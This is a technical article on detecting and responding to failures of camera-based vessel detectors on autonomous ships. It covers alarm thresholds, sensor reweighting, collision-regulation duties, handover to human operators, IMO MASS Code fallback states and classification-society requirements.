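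- A wooden dummy stood outside the zone, where only the laser scanner detected it. The monitor reported agreement.
- The dummy stood inside the zone, and again only the laser scanner detected it. The monitor reported disagreement.
- A traffic light stood inside the zone, where both sensors detected it. The monitor reported agreement.

All three results were as expected, but three correct results are compatible with an error rate of up to 63%. The monitor also treats two empty lists as agreement, so on an empty sea it would show a green light even if the camera were blind.

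The same research group has since moved its tests to a full-size Volkswagen. In a car park in 2026, Aslam and colleagues placed a poster of a car in its path. The camera network classified the poster as a truck, while the laser-scanner network found no vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. A separate monitor for unfamiliar images stopped the car for a person lying on the road. After the researchers retrained the network on the recording, it recognised the person in a repeat of the scene. The repeat did not test whether it would recognise someone lying elsewhere or in a different position. The researchers call these tests qualitative and plan to take measurements on public roads.

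Stopping at the first disagreement would not work at sea. If a ship has ten encounters an hour and a healthy detector leaves 8% of them unmatched, the ship would stop about every 75 minutes. Wang and colleagues also give a laser scanner's range as up to about 200 metres, which is too short for most ships to avoid a collision.

A third approach resembles AIS. *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring* (Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cars and roadside sensors share their detections by radio. Software would combine these detections with the positions that vehicles and pedestrians broadcast, then check each car's perception against the result. Unlike AIS, this system could report a pedestrian who carries no transmitter, if another car saw them. The paper describes a plan to test the idea by deleting detections in a driving simulator, but reports no results. A ship's tester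 can also delete detections to test the alarm rule, but this does not test how the detector responds to a damaged image.

### The assessments of Orca AI

Two classification societies have assessed the camera system made by Orca AI, which supplies automated lookout equipment. Public accounts of these assessments do not mention whether the system can detect its own failures.

ClassNK gave Orca AI's system a Technology Qualification for its use in DFFAS+, a Japanese autonomous-ship project. According to the company's press release, *Orca AI Receives ClassNK Qualification for Autonomous Ship Perception* (The Maritime Executive, 2026), the qualification confirmed that the system met the performance requirements for autonomous navigation. The installation's three units have daylight and thermal cameras that together cover the full horizon. The press release mentions work on perception accuracy,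 sensor fusion and benchmarking but gives no test figures.

Lloyd's Register, a British classification society, assessed the system on a container ship that sailed 828 nautical miles from Italy to Malta by way of Montenegro. According to Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register evaluates AI-based nautical navigation*, an assessor on board compared the system with established navigation references. The assessment combined crew feedback with precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall. The article gives no values for either measure and does not mention tests with a dirty lens or any other fault.

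The assessors may have tested failure detection without publishing the results. But a single 828-nautical-mile voyage could not establish a low false-alarm rate. The voyage takes about 55 hours at 15 knots, and no false alarms in that time would support only an upper limit of about one every 18 hours.

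## Choosing what the ship does when the alarm fires

An alarm means the camera detector has missed more vessels than usual over the past few hours. It does not identify a particular vessel on a collision course. The response therefore has to change how the ship sails until someone finds and repairs the fault, and it should take effect before the next small boat appears.

### Matching the response to the evidence

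The more a response disrupts the ship's operation, the more evidence it needs. The CUSUM score measures the strength of that evidence, so the software can trigger a different response at each of several score levels. The next table uses the test tuned to an unmatched rate of 32% and assumes ten encounters an hour.

| Score | Average delay after a fault | Average time between false alarms | Response |
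|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 hour | Half a day | Save the images, pan the camera towards unmatched tracks, run the lens check |
| 5 | 2 hours | 1 week | Give the camera less weight, call a lookout or the remote operator, slow down if time is short |
| 7.4 | 3 hours | 11 weeks | Treat the detector as failed until someone has inspected it |

A healthy detector triggers the first alarm level about twice a day. That is too often to disturb a person, but harmless if the ship only saves a few images. The recheck must also establish whether the camera is at fault. If the three comparisons suggest that the fault is in the radar, AIS or gyrocompass, giving the camera less weight would discount the better evidence.

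The table leaves out handing over control and entering a fallback state because those actions depend on what else the ship can still rely on. If an officer is on the bridge in clear weather, a good lookout may be enough even when the camera detector has failed completely. An uncrewed ship that has also lost its link to shore may need to enter a fallback state at a score of 5.

Calling a person has little downside, but that person needs time to understand the situation. The ship should therefore call at the same alarm level at which it reduces the camera's weight, even if it later turns out not to need help.

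### Giving the camera less weight

Suppose that radar tracks an object and the camera detector finds nothing there. Software that fuses the channels can use Bayes' rule to update the odds that the track is a real vessel. If the vessel is real, the chance of a camera miss is 1 − p, where p is the detection probability. If the track is false, there is only empty water to see, so a miss is almost certain. The rule then becomes

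new odds = old odds × (1 − p)

If 3% of tracks are false, the prior odds that a track is real are 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1. The next table gives the resulting chance that it is real.

| Detection probability in the software | 3% false tracks | 28% false tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (healthy) | 62% | 11% |
| 0.70 (salt on the lens) | 91% | 44% |
| 0 (blocked sector) | 97% | 72% |

If salt has lowered the true value of p to 0.70 and the software still uses 0.95, it gives the track a 62% probability of being a vessel, when the correct value is 91%. Collision-avoidance software that ignores objects below 70% would then let the ship sail towards a probable vessel. Giving the camera less weight means lowering p in this calculation, for one sector if the fault is local and for the whole image otherwise.

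The boxes that the detector still produces need separate treatment. Salt on the camera can hide boats but seldom causes false detections, so a box is still good evidence, and a kayak that only the camera reports should stay in the fused picture. If a software update makes the detector mistake wave crests for boats, its boxes should be given less weight too. If the camera mount has shifted, the software should correct the camera angle or allow for a larger bearing error. In every case, the check must keep using the detector's own output so that it can measure a recovery.

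### What the collision regulations require

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) are the traffic rules for ships. Under the MASS Code, IMO expects autonomous ships to follow them and gives these ships no privilege over conventional ones.

Rules 5 and 6 apply at all times. Rule 5 requires a proper lookout by sight and hearing and by all other available means that suit the circumstances. If the camera detector was keeping the visual lookout, radar and AIS do not replace it when it fails, so a person has to watch, either on deck or through a working camera. Rule 6 requires a safe speed, one at which the ship can take effective action and stop in time. The factors it lists include visibility, traffic, the ship's manoeuvrability and the chance that radar will miss small vessels. The last factor matters more without the camera detector, so a speed that was safe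 before the fault may be too high afterwards.

Rule 19 covers ships that are not in sight of one another in or near restricted visibility, which the rules define by fog, mist, falling snow, heavy rain, sandstorms and similar causes. Salt on a lens does not count as restricted visibility. On a clear day, two ships are in sight of one another if either can be observed visually from the other, even if one ship's camera has failed.

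A ship's duties when other ships are in sight conflict with its duties under Rule 19. When two powered ships in sight of each other cross, one gives way and the other has to keep its course and speed. Under Rule 19, neither ship has right of way, and both may have to act. A ship that switched to Rule 19 because of a camera fault might turn or slow down when the other ship's officer expected it to hold its course. The software should therefore use the measured visibility to decide whether Rule 19 applies, and use the unmatched rate only to decide how far to rely on the camera. Thick fog may change both decisions at once.

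The duty to keep course and speed also limits when a ship can slow down. If the alarm sounds while the ship has this duty, a sudden drop in speed may disrupt the other vessel's manoeuvre. It is better to slow down after that encounter and before the next, unless the other vessel fails to give way. A camera fault also does not normally entitle a ship to show the "not under command" signals, which are for ships that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require.

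### The time budget

Suppose that the ship makes 12 knots and a small boat approaches head-on at 8 knots. The two close at 20 knots. If the ship first detects the boat at one nautical mile, it has

1 / 20 hour = 3 minutes

before they meet. At 6 knots the closing speed is 14 knots, which leaves 4.3 minutes. The ship gains this time only if it has already slowed down. If it begins to slow when it detects the boat and takes five minutes to lose the 6 knots, the time to contact rises only from 3 minutes to 3.3. The camera alarm should therefore trigger the reduction in speed, without waiting for a boat.

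Several steps have to fit into this time. The radar tracker may take a minute to show the trend of the boat's motion. Suppose the operator can decide from that trend, without waiting for the three-minute prediction, and needs a minute and a half to understand the situation and order a turn. If the ship then needs another minute to move clear, the total is 3.5 minutes.

| Ship's speed | Time to contact | Time to spare |
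|---|---|---|
| 12 knots | 3.0 minutes | −0.5 minutes |
| 6 knots | 4.3 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| 3 knots | 5.5 minutes | 2.0 minutes |

The same calculation gives a speed limit. If R is the detection range in nautical miles, T the time needed in minutes and b the boat's speed in knots, the ship's speed should not exceed

v = 60·R/T − b

With R = 1, T = 3.5 and b = 8, the limit is about 9 knots. If the ship detects the boat only at half a mile, the limit falls below 1 knot, which is too slow for most ships to steer, so the ship needs a person or a second camera that can see further. For a kayak that neither radar nor the failed camera detects, the formula gives no safe speed, though a slower ship gives the kayaker more time to get out of the way.

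An experiment on simulated cars shows that an alarm's value depends sharply on its timing. In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) drove a half-metre model car through crossing traffic in a physics simulator. They counted an alarm as useful only if it sounded at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment when braking could prevent the collision. Of 2,000 test scenes, 309 ended in a collision that braking could have prevented when the scene began. One alarm measured how hard the car's steering software was working to avoid obstacles, and another combined 15 tests of distance and closing speed.

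The first alarm sounded in time in 69% of these collisions, the second in 47% and at least one of them in 75%. An alarm also sounded in the other 78 collisions, but the best one was typically 0.05 seconds too late. An ordinary detection score would count those alarms as successes.

Chahine and colleagues then reran the 85 scenes in which only the first alarm had been in time, with the car braking fully from the alarm onwards, and the car avoided 82 of the collisions. They had not yet tested braking at times without an alarm, so some of this benefit may come from braking itself rather than the alarm's timing. In another test, delaying every measurement by a tenth of a second raised the number of preventable collisions from 309 to 969. A ship has minutes to react rather than the car's fractions of a second, but it also responds far more slowly.

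### Open sea, narrow channel and berth

The best response also depends on how much room the ship has.

| Response | Open sea | Narrow channel | Berth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less weight for the camera | Often enough at first | Not enough alone, because radar may merge vessels with the banks | Little help, because radar and AIS are too coarse for the last metres |
| Slow down | Before reaching areas with small craft | Only to the lowest speed at which the ship steers well | Before the approach begins |
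| Lookout or remote operator | Yes | Yes, before entry if possible | Yes, before the approach |
| Hand over control | If traffic builds up | Normally | Normally |
| Fallback state | A slow, steady course, or stopping with room to drift | Continuing under control to a waiting area | Breaking off the approach, or staying moored |

Stopping the ship can be dangerous, especially in a channel. A large ship may travel a mile or more before it stops, and it then can't steer because too little water flows over the rudder. Wind and current continue to move it. In a channel 200 metres wide, a one-knot cross-current carries a stopped ship from the middle to the edge in just over three minutes. Vessels behind may also have no room to pass. Anchoring could limit the drift, but Rule 9 requires ships to avoid anchoring in a narrow channel if circumstances allow. These dangers are smaller in open water,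 though a stopped ship still cannot avoid a vessel whose crew has not noticed it.

The comparison excludes moored boats, so the ship may have no eligible encounters as it approaches a berth. In that case, a fault that begins during the approach will raise no alarm. The crew or remote operator should therefore test the camera before the approach, for instance by checking that charted beacons appear at the right bearings and that the detector finds a nearby tug.

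Shipowners most want to leave the bridge empty on the open sea. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* describes a study for a 325,000-tonne ore carrier by the Korean companies Avikus, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and Polaris Shipping, with the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a classification society. The bridge would be unmanned in light traffic, with the crew still on board. Polaris plans to use the ship's operating data to decide when the bridge can be unmanned, taking crew response times into account.

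A camera alarm on such a ship would be a good reason to call the crew back. If an officer needs five minutes to reach the bridge and adjust to the dark, calling when a boat appears at one mile is too late at any speed in the time-budget table, because the other steps also take time. The alarm may fire hours before the next boat appears, so calling the officer then leaves plenty of time.

### Degraded and fallback states under the MASS Code

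Under paragraphs 8.3.3 and 8.4 of the Code, a camera detector operating outside its operational design domain (ODD) puts the ship in a degraded state, or in a fallback state if the ship also leaves its operational envelope (OE). Which applies depends on how the designer defined the envelope. IMO expects the envelope to cover all reasonably foreseeable degraded states, and degradation from a dirty lens is foreseeable.

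Suppose one entry in the envelope allows the ship to continue at up to 9 knots with a degraded camera detector if visibility exceeds two miles, the radar is healthy, a remote operator is watching, and no more than five vessels are within six nautical miles. The next table shows what happens to one ship over a bad night.

| Event | State under the Code | What the ship does |
|---|---|---|
| Salt hides part of the image, and the other conditions hold | Degraded | Slows to 9 knots and continues |
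| The link to the operator fails | Outside the OE, so it enters a fallback state | Takes a predefined slow course into open water |
| A propulsion failure prevents it from following that course | Beyond the fallback state | Activates a contingency plan |

The Code also defines an unsafe state, in which a ship is outside its envelope but has not entered a fallback state. Omitting the degraded camera from the envelope makes the unsafe state more likely, because the software then has no agreed limit at which to act. One provision on system design confusingly uses "fallback state" for continued operation at reduced performance, but a designer should follow the formal definition, which is narrower.

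Fallback states have to be predefined, testable and assessed for risk. Depending on that assessment, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time, and none should carry an intolerable risk. The Code does not prescribe particular manoeuvres. Given the dangers of stopping, a design whose only fallback is a full stop would be hard to defend in a channel. The record attached to the ship's certificate lists each fallback state, the conditions for entering it and, if there is more than one state, the order in which they are used. An inspector can therefore compare the camera's alarm rules with what the flag state approved.

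### Handing over to a person

Under paragraph 8.7.2, crew and remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions. Under paragraph 8.7.4, they should also have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness and assume responsibility. IMO doesn't specify how many seconds this takes, so each designer has to measure how long the ship's own crew and remote operators need.

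A tester can measure takeover time in drills by triggering an alert at a random time and recording how long the operator takes to give a correct order. The average is a poor guide because about half of takeovers will be slower. If 59 independent drills under realistic conditions all end within two minutes, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of takeovers will take two minutes or less. The drills should include an operator who is busy with another ship and an officer who was asleep, if the design allows either.

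A "camera fault" light alone does not give the operator sufficient information. The operator also needs to know which bearings are affected, when the misses began, which vessels radar now detects without a camera match, and how the fused picture has changed. Saved images of the last few misses may let the operator identify the fault in seconds.

Before the handover to a remote operator, the recheck should try to distinguish a dirty lens from a fault in the detector's network or software. If salt covers the glass, the operator has no better view than the detector and needs another camera or a person on board. If the network or software is at fault, the video is still good, and the operator can see the boats that the detector misses.

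The handover of control can also go wrong. Under the Code's chapter on remote operations, only one location should be able to exercise control at a time, both ship and shore should be able to see which one has it, and the ship should stay under control throughout. The means of override should be simple, immediate and independent of the navigation software. These provisions favour a handover well before a close encounter. Even a brief doubt about who is steering uses up much of a three-minute encounter.

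### Alerts and alarm overload

Two examples in chapter 13 of the Code fit a camera alarm. One is an equipment failure that removes redundancy or significantly increases risk. The other is a system critical to the ship's operation that exceeds its ODD or is about to. The second supports sending an alert before the detector reaches its limit.

IMO's standard for bridge alerts has four priorities: emergency alarm, alarm, warning and caution. A caution could report that the detector is unverified because the sea is empty. A warning suits a score of 5 with no traffic nearby. An alarm suits a degraded detector in traffic, when someone has to act at once.

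IMO also wants no more than one alert per situation, where practicable. A smear across the lens could trigger alerts from two sector scores, the overall score and the image-quality monitor within an hour. The software should combine these into one alert, with details available on request, and update it as evidence arrives. Each alert should include the likely consequences of the fault, and a person should be able to acknowledge it only at a station in charge of the task.

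False alarms add up when one person watches several ships. The rule that requires five misses in a window of 20 gave nine or ten alarms a month in busy water, about two thirds of them false. An operator with ten such ships would receive about 95 alarms a month, or three a day. The CUSUM test at a threshold of 5 would add only about ten false alarms a week across the fleet, but in rough seas false radar tracks could raise that to about one a day on every ship. An operator who repeatedly finds the lens clean after an alarm may well start acknowledging alerts without checking.

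A storm or satellite-navigation interference can affect all ships in one area, so their alerts arrive together, just when each ship needs more attention. Under the Code, an abnormal situation that concerns more than one ship is classified as an alarm. The software ashore should identify the common cause and raise one alarm about the interference instead of ten about cameras. Under the Code, stations with several ships should also sort alerts by ship and be able to pass the handling of selected ships to another station. A company that adds a second ship to a centre approved for one may have to review the assumptions behind the approval.

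After an alarm, the record matters as much as the alert. Paragraph 9.10 calls for at least 30 days of stored data, detailed enough to restore a complete record of operations, including automated decisions. For the check, that record includes the encounters, the scores, the threshold, the software version, each change in the camera's weight and the operator's actions. At the earlier rate of 43 gigabytes a day, 30 days of images take up about 1.3 terabytes per camera. Thirty days is too short to study faults that occur about every 1,000 hours, or six weeks, but the encounter records and the images of unmatched vessels are small enough to keep for years.

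### What classification societies require

Owners usually also have to satisfy a classification society. DNV has class notations, which are labels on a ship's certificate, for autonomous and remotely operated ships. According to DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*, the notations took effect on 1 January 2025 and combine a risk-based process with functional requirements. DNV expects a ship with these notations to respond to abnormal events and to monitor and respond to incidents that could harm people, the environment or the ship. It leaves much of the detail to the risk analysis because it anticipates designs that fixed rules could not cover.

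DNV's *AROS Class Notations* distinguishes four modes: remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. In decision support, the software only gives advice. In supervised autonomy, it acts without waiting for approval, but a person can see its planned actions and stop it. The document gives an example of a ship that may use decision support in some parts of a voyage and supervised autonomy in others. If the camera alarm fires on a ship with both modes, a natural response is to switch from supervised autonomy to decision support, so that a person confirms each manoeuvre.

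Under the American Bureau of Shipping's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024), an operator must be able to regain control from the autonomous function at all times. The risk assessment must show that a failure of the function will not leave the ship in an uncontrollable situation. If the live video fails partly or fully, the operator must have an effective backup for situational awareness and decisions. This last requirement does not clearly cover a detector that misses vessels when the video is good, so a designer should include that case in the risk assessment.

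ABS also ties its technical requirements to supervision. In its examples, collision avoidance belongs to the most serious of three consequence categories. A function in that category is low risk with continuous supervision on board, medium risk with periodic supervision on board, and high risk with no operator on board, however closely a remote operator watches. For medium and high risk, the data network must keep critical tasks running after any single failure. A camera alarm that calls an officer to the bridge therefore moves the ship towards the level of supervision that ABS considers safest, but it doesn't change the approved risk category.

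| Issue | IMO | ABS | DNV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | Simple, independent and immediate override | Possible at all times | A person can stop or override in supervised autonomy |
| After a failure | Fallback state if the ship leaves its OE | No uncontrollable situation | Ability to respond to abnormal events |
| Losing the view | Other safe means if the navigation system fails | Backup if the video fails | Risk analysis for the particular design |

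*ST Engineering's AUTONOMAST Secures DNV Approval in Principle* (Ozberk, 2026) describes a kit that turns crewed vessels into uncrewed ones and combines radar with panoramic cameras. The kit has passed a first assessment under DNV's rules. The assessment covered fallback behaviour, fault management and remote supervision, and ST Engineering calls it the first of its kind. An approval in principle confirms that a design is feasible but does not permit operation on every vessel. Ozberk gives no results from tests with a failing camera.

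### When acting on alarms costs more than it saves

A false alarm costs something each time the ship acts on it. Above a certain false-alarm rate, the ship would do better to ignore the check. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked out this break-even rate for monitors that watch robots. In simplified form it is

break-even rate = q/(1 − q) × S/C

Here q is the share of attempts that fail, S is the average saving per failure (counting undetected failures as zero), and C is the cost of acting on a false alarm.

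They tested the formula on simulated robot arms that moved objects. After an alarm the robot stopped, reset the scene and started again. A reset cost 1 unit, and a typical successful attempt cost 0.1. In one set of tests, 13.7% of attempts failed. The monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm made no progress, detected 88% of the failures, on average 87 steps before the time limit. This saved about 0.079 units per failure. A false alarm cost 1.24 units, because the robot had to reset and repeat an attempt that would have succeeded. The result is

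0.137/0.863 × 0.079/1.24 ≈ 1.0%

The robot monitor had a false-alarm rate of 7.25%, so acting on its alarms gave worse results than ignoring them. The designers had set the threshold for a rate of 5%, but the rate rose on new data. Even a hypothetical monitor that detected every failure immediately would have been worth acting on only if its false-alarm rate was no higher than 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the robot's control software. A rule that used no sensor and stopped every attempt at step 168 also did better than the monitor.

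The response to an alarm mattered as much as the monitor. When the robot briefly froze, moved its arm back and continued instead of resetting, the extra cost of acting on alarms fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. Even so, in the two main sets of tests, no monitor was reliably cheaper than never intervening. The manoeuvre could also do harm. In one set it raised the number of failures that had a recoverable moment from 14 of 66 to 33, but in another it lowered the number from 51 of 87 to 41. One monitor saved money in some tests where failures were more common, including a set in which 34% of attempts failed.

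The 1% figure does not apply to ships, because every failure in these tests only wasted an attempt by running out of time, while a failing ship camera can lead to a collision. The formula still applies if the designer can estimate S and C. With the window rule from earlier, 1% of windows degraded, 82% detection and 1.8% false alarms, there are about 2.2 false alarms for each correct one. The response is therefore worthwhile only if the benefit of a correct alarm is more than 2.2 times the harm of a false one. If only 0.1% of windows are degraded, the factor is 22.

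Suppose, for illustration, that sailing on with an unnoticed fault carries a one in 10,000 chance of a collision, and that a collision costs as much as 100,000 hours of the ship's time. The expected loss is then 10 hours. Slowing from 12 to 6 knots for two hours delays the ship by one hour. If this removes the risk, each correct alarm saves a net 9 hours and the false alarms that come with it waste 2.2 hours, so slowing is worthwhile. Stopping for six hours is not, because it would save a net 4 hours and waste 13 on false alarms.

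Such a calculation covers injury and death only if the designer puts a value on them, and its estimate of collision risk will be rough. It is most useful for comparing responses to one alarm. It also supports trying the least disruptive recheck first, since a false alarm that a panning camera exposes within a minute barely affects the voyage.

### Restoring trust in the camera

The first condition for restoring full weight to the camera is that someone has found the cause of the fault. They clean the lens, check the mount against a landmark or reinstall the previous software, and record what they found. A falling CUSUM score is not enough, because the score drops after every match, and a few large ships in good light can bring it back to zero while the lens is still dirty. Under the Code, qualified people on board or ashore should verify the cause of a fault and correct it, and the system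 should restart safely after maintenance.

The second condition is fresh evidence that the repair worked. The software can run the earlier bet in reverse, starting from zero after the repair. Each match adds 0.30 to a recovery score and each miss subtracts 1.39, and this time the score can fall below zero. The software restores the camera's full weight when the score reaches 3, which can happen after as few as ten matches in a row. By Ville's inequality, a detector that still leaves 32% of encounters unmatched has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 3, provided that the misses do not cluster. A healthy detector takes about 18 encounters on average, or nearly two hours in busy water and nine hours in quiet water.

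These encounters have to test the part that failed. If the fault was in one sector of the image, matches elsewhere don't show whether that sector works. Waiting for 18 vessels to cross one of ten sectors could take most of a day, so the crew can pan the camera or, where it is safe, turn the ship to bring known vessels and landmarks into that sector. Droplets also do more harm at low contrast, so daytime matches should not clear an alarm that sounded at dusk.

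Misses caused by low sun or fog can end without a repair, when the ship turns or the fog lifts. The software could then restore the detector's weight automatically once measurements confirm that the cause has gone and the recovery score has reached 3. If nobody can find a cause, the detector should keep its reduced weight until a person decides whether to restore it. Keeping the weight reduced also prevents the ship from switching back and forth between modes, with a new handover each time.

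The operator should replay the recorded voyages with any new version of the network before putting it into service. A recovery score alone is not enough, because the old baseline may no longer apply. After software changes, IMO also expects the company to re-evaluate the ship's concept of operations, the document that describes how the ship works.

When the camera returns to full weight, the check can restart its main score at 2.5, as it does after a long gap in traffic, so it responds faster if the repair has failed.
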